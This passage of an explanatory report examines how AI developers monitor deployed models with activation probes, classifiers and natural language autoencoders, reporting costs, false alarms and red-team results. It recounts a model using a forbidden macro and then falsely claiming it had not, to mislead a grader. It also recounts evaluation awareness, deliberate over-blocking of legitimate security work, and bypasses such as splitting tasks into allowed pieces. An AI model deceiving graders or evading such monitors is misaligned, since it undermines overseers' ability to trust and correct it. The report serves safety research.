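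*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the sign of suspicion appeared on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude's website. The difference is in the expected direction. Among 50 internal programming sessions, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Describing activations in English hasn't removed the familiar confusion between the subject of a conversation, here evaluations, and the model's judgement that it is being evaluated.

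An NLA could in principle reveal a harm that no one had thought to train a probe for. During testing, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions had forbidden, then added a line to its script saying it had used no macros. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model meant to mislead a grader, although its written reasoning did not mention this. Few developers would have had a labelled dataset for training a probe to detect this behaviour.

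The descriptions can serve as a tripwire, though, only if someone or something reads them and decides when to raise an alarm. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this when it audits models with its interpretability tools. An investigator reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires a link between the internal state and a concrete choice by the model. By that standard, awareness of being tested affected 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. An alarm built this way is subject to errors in both the descriptions and the judge's scoring.

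It also needs far more computation than a probe. If each description had 150 tokens, a full-sized copy of the model would have to generate 7,500 tokens to describe 50 activations, more than most replies contain. That is practical for an audit or a few suspicious cases, but hardly for every conversation.

The costs in the table are additions to the computation of the monitored model itself.

| Method | What it reads | Added cost | What it catches best | What it depends on |
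|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, from the prompt or the reply | About 0.1% or less | Kinds of harm or cheating that resemble its training examples, including ones the model doesn't mention | Good labels, a signal in the activations, and refitting after the model changes |
| Self-assessment | The whole conversation, through the model that took part in it | Under 2% | Misuse by users, including kinds absent from its training data | A capable model that the user hasn't talked round and that answers honestly |
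| Monitor of written reasoning | The text a model writes before it answers or acts | A second model's reading of all that text | Plans and doubts that the model puts into words | Reasoning that stays informative and that the agent hasn't altered |
| Natural language autoencoder | Single activations, turned into English | A full-sized model's description of each activation, plus a judge | Unspoken suspicions and intentions that nobody thought to look for | Descriptions that are true in substance, and a judge that can tell a subject from an intention |

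## Probe monitors in service at Anthropic and Google

The fullest public record of a probe on live traffic comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It succeeds the company's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, text classifiers trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of rules, the "constitution". The rules allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries.

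The 2025 design checked prompts and replies separately, so an attacker could try to make each look harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt while Claude is writing. This caught more attacks but used 50 per cent more compute. The team then added a smaller classifier to screen traffic first and pass about 10 per cent of it to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe replaces the smaller classifier.

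| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate is 87 per cent lower than the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. It is only about a third lower than the 0.073 per cent in the table, and both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences may only reflect the traffic. The probe's clear benefit is an eightfold reduction in computation.

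### How the probe scores an exchange

The probe joins a token's activations from every layer into one list and gives each number its own weight. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the list has 188,416 numbers. Scoring a token takes about 377,000 operations, compared with roughly eight billion for a language model of four billion parameters. On a fixed collection of jailbreaks, the all-layer probe let about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeed, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. But those jailbreaks weren't written to defeat this probe, and Bailey and colleagues' optimised inputs had got past monitors that read several layers, so the result doesn't show that reading more layers stops an attacker who can search for weaknesses.

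The probe runs while Claude is writing, and a single flag stops the rest of the reply, so one stray token could cut off a harmless answer. Anthropic therefore smooths the scores, as Google's researchers did for Gemini. During training, the score at each token is the average for that token and the 15 before it:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. In use, the system keeps a running average and updates it slightly with each new token, so it only has to store one number between tokens.

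Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Many harmful exchanges open with text that could also begin a harmless one. If half of the exchanges with a given opening later turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50 per cent on that opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting each token's penalty according to how suspicious the probe finds that token:

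loss = Σ wₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

Here y is the label and ℓ is the log loss. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens s in the exchange. The constant τ sets how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and the team used τ = 1.

If an exchange has smoothed scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three points, the third point gets 99.7 per cent of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, a plain average of the penalties would be 1.73, almost all of it for the low scores on the opening. The weighted penalty is only 0.03, because the probe gave the harmful passage a high score. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted penalty is 4.00, compared with a plain average of 1.40, because the high score would have stopped a legitimate reply. In tests, dropping either the smoothing or the weighting let more attacks through, and dropping both let through the most.

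The training labels came from another Constitutional Classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic compares the probe's signal to Claude's gut intuitions, present before Claude has decided what to do. The paper's experiments show that Claude's activations can predict the verdicts of a classifier that has learned the company's rules. They don't test the comparison to gut intuitions, for instance by steering the model along the probe's weights. Predicting those verdicts may be enough for blocking weapons requests, but it is weaker evidence about what Claude itself recognises than the reply inversion task gave for smaller models.

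### The second stage and the combined score

The team compared the probe with two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each detector to flag 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

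It also flagged more benign scientific requests, though the paper doesn't report how many more. Matching false alarm rates on general chat can hide this difference, because few people there ask about pathogens or reagents. A biologist could therefore trigger far more false alarms than the 0.1 per cent rate suggests.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The two text classifiers also ranked the attacks more similarly to each other than the probe and the Haiku classifier did. Cunningham and colleagues take this to mean that the probe's errors are more independent. This evidence is indirect, since two detectors can rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few. The lower number of successful attacks is more convincing. The team chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates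 the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

In the production system, the probe watches every exchange and passes it to the Haiku classifier if the score crosses a threshold. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Suppose the system blocks when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the reply continues. If the probe gives 5 and the classifier still gives −3, the result is 1.4, and the system blocks. A high probe score can therefore cause a block even when the classifier scores the exchange as harmless. The classifier can't cause a block when the probe's score is below the first threshold, because it never receives the exchange.

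### A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic

Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the second stage cleared more than 99 per cent of those exchanges, so the full system flagged only 0.05 per cent of traffic. A probe that blocked on its own at the same threshold would have stopped about one exchange in 18.

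Even if all 500 flags were mistakes, the system wrongly flagged only about 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, a very low rate for any monitor. But the paper doesn't report how many flags reviewers confirmed as real misuse. If one query in 100,000 sought help with such weapons, a million queries would contain ten, and at least 490 of the 500 flags would be false. Anthropic gives 0.05 per cent as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The two rates are nearly the same if misuse is rare, but neither is a count of confirmed errors.

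The record contains even less about misses, because nobody checked the other 999,500 queries in each million for misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment later found misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, although much of it was outside the subjects this system covers.

A shadow deployment also can't show how people react to being blocked, because it doesn't block anyone. Some legitimate users would reword their question and set off the system again, and attackers would begin to learn which prompts fail.

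### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic measured robustness by paying outside red-teamers up to $35,000 to find one strategy that broke the system on eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a strategy that reached this level of detail on all eight questions.

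Cunningham and colleagues call the new system the most robust they tested, but the comparison is uncertain because testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the rate found for the two text classifiers in sequence, that many attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 48 per cent of the time. At the rate of the 2025 design, they would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The new system may be better than the counts suggest, because the testers of the later systems also had sample questions and grading criteria, which should have made their work easier. Still, the evidence that the new system is about as robust as the others and uses much less compute is stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

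A bounty also doesn't attract every kind of attacker. None of its participants found a strategy that got the two-classifier system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The team found that ordinary software faults could work as jailbreaks too. A probe offers no protection if a configuration error keeps its alarm from reaching the component that stops the reply.

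### The same design in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safeguards against cyberattacks use a probe on the model's activations to screen all traffic. The probe escalates anything suspicious to a separate language-model classifier, and the results from both determine whether to block it.

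The card describes a probe only for cybersecurity. Fable 5 also has safeguards for biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic calls them all classifiers but doesn't make clear whether they use activations.

When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The API returns a block by default, with a category that gives the reason, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer automatically.

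The classifiers' training data emphasised long tasks carried out by agents, where Anthropic expected the most widespread abuse. One test used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. A low miss rate is therefore not enough to judge a tripwire on long tasks, because an agent may do a good deal of work before the tripwire fires.

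Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards on ExploitBench. Other tests did involve evasion:

- An automated attacker completed 5 per cent of a set of short offensive tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent with Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get a complete long one.
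- A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts. Two succeeded on individual tasks, and none worked across tasks.

Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, which was protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and by a similar probe. Because each probe is specific to one model, this one was trained on the same data as Fable 5's probe but on Opus 4.8's activations. Participants also had no API access and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges that real attackers may have both advantages.

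### The safety margin

Fable 5's false alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories:

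| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
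| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the safety margin causes some blocks |

Under this scheme, a professional who has a client's permission to attack its network should expect to be blocked. Anthropic would not count the block as a false positive, because the classifier worked as intended. Any false positive rate the company published would therefore understate how often the safeguards stop legitimate work.

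Anthropic has not published a false positive rate for Fable 5. Its launch announcement said that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper bound on total disruption and not a measure of false positives. It also can't be compared with the 0.05 per cent from Sonnet 4.5, which counted single queries rather than sessions and covered only weapons.

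According to the system card, Fable 5 with the classifiers switched on refused 0.01 per cent of benign requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49 per cent on Claude's website. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the test covered 16 policy areas, most of them unrelated to hacking, and a harmless request that Opus 4.8 answered after a handover presumably didn't count as a refusal.

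Handing over to a weaker model makes a large margin easier to defend. Suppose C_F is the cost of a false alarm, C_M the cost of a miss, and p the chance that a request is harmful. Stopping the request is worthwhile when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1 per cent. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is only a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold for switching to Opus 4.8 is about 0.1 per cent. These ratios are invented, and the real ones vary a great deal between users. Someone who wants an explanation of a log file may not notice the change of model, while a biologist who pays for Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 isn't good enough loses most of the benefit.

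When the alarm catches an attacker, the handover still gives them Opus 4.8's answer, subject to that model's own safeguards. The alarm therefore removes only the extra help that Fable 5 would have given. Anthropic accepts this limit and concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does.

### Visible and silent responses

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, one of its safeguards reduced its help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of the limits on AI researchers, including a complaint that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced the silent safeguard with a classifier that triggers a visible handover. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* had objected to the secrecy. An update to the article credits Anthropic with acting quickly but says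 the change doesn't fully restore trust.

The argument for not telling users when a safeguard intervenes is that attackers learn little. But other users who get a poor answer also can't tell whether the model failed or a safeguard intervened, so they can't report false alarms. Anthropic loses a source of information about its own errors, and users have reason to doubt good answers too.

Visible handovers cause a milder version of this problem for people who measure models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an outside test in which Fable 5's overall pass rate was 22.0 per cent, but the rate on tasks that went to Opus 4.8 was 17.6 per cent. The overall score combines results from two models, and it can change even if Fable 5 doesn't, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

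The systems described so far respond to an alarm in six ways:

| Response | Example | Cost of a false alarm to the user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record it only | Shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 | None | Nothing |
| Escalate to a classifier | First stage of Anthropic's systems | Little, if the classifier clears the exchange | Nothing, unless a block follows |
| Flag for later review | Self-assessment | Somebody may read the conversation | Nothing at first, and the harmful reply still arrives |
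| Limit the model silently | Fable 5's first safeguard on AI development | A worse answer with no explanation | Little |
| Hand over with a notice | Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | An answer from a weaker model | That this prompt failed |
| Block with a reason | Fable 5 through the API | No answer | That this prompt failed, and in which category |

Anthropic could let its probe fire on 5.5 per cent of Sonnet 4.5 traffic because a false alarm at the escalation stage has almost no consequences. The choice between the last two responses and later review depends more on the kind of harm. Later review is enough for misuse that builds up over many conversations, such as a fraud operation, but it comes too late if a single reply could do serious damage.

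### Changes after launch

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could also find the software flaws Fable 5 had found, and the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

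The new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether closing a bypass that posed little practical danger was worth the extra false alarms. The government's order, however, gave the company little choice but to close it.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still handed over, by then to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic achieved the reduction by rewriting the constitution to exempt benign uses in detail and then retraining the classifier on new examples. It checked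 that harmful and research-level requests still generally triggered the classifier, but it published no miss rate from before or after the change.

The 85 per cent cut shows how many of the earlier alarms came from the rules defining what to catch. A better detector trained on the original rules would have raised those alarms too.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described the same sequence of probe and classifier. The new safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to fire than Opus 5's. One change was again to the rules. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where such searches more often help attackers.

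To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's. This comes closer to a false positive rate on real work than anything in the Fable 5 card, although it relies on the language model's labels and covers only one kind of work. A second test, on searches for software flaws, used traffic flagged by Anthropic's "monitoring linear probes". That sample excludes any requests the probes missed, so the test can't reveal gaps in their coverage.

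Trajectory Labs, an outside red-teaming company, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and got no complete working exploit from it alone. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into smaller requests that Anthropic's rules allow, and in four of those they eventually obtained an exploit with the help of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. Even so, better probes may not catch this method, because an alarm that judges one conversation at a time has little to detect when each conversation is acceptable by itself.

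Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has kept all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. Anthropic says the data will help it find attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives. The company could also use these records to have people label a random sample of alarms, and then publish the share that were wrong. The records would help much less in estimating misses, because misuse is so rare.

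### Google and OpenAI

Google has disclosed much less about live use. Kramár and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that their findings had informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They reported detailed error rates on test sets but gave no false positive rate, miss rate or number of alarms for the probes in service.

Google's test results don't show how its live probes perform, because the paper doesn't establish that those probes use the design and threshold that performed best in the tests. The probe that Google's team selected fired on 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding traffic, compared with the 5.5 per cent that Anthropic's probe escalated. These rates can't be used to judge which probe is better, because the companies were looking for different harms and chose thresholds for different purposes. The rate at which a first-stage probe fires also reflects the system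 around it more than the quality of the probe.

OpenAI also checks biology-related content in stages. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI, which describes the first stage as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content concerns biology. If it does, the content goes to a second classifier that uses more compute. The description doesn't mention activations, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI uses a probe, and it includes no error rates.

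Cunningham and colleagues contrast this topic filter with their own first stage, which they trained to detect jailbreak attempts. The contrast looks weaker in later models. According to the models' cards, the probe in Fable 5 escalates traffic it flags as suspicious, while the probe in Fable 5.1 escalates traffic it flags as "cyber related". If the later wording is exact, the Fable 5.1 probe mainly detects the topic, and harm is judged afterwards, using a classifier that reads the text and the probe's share of the final score.
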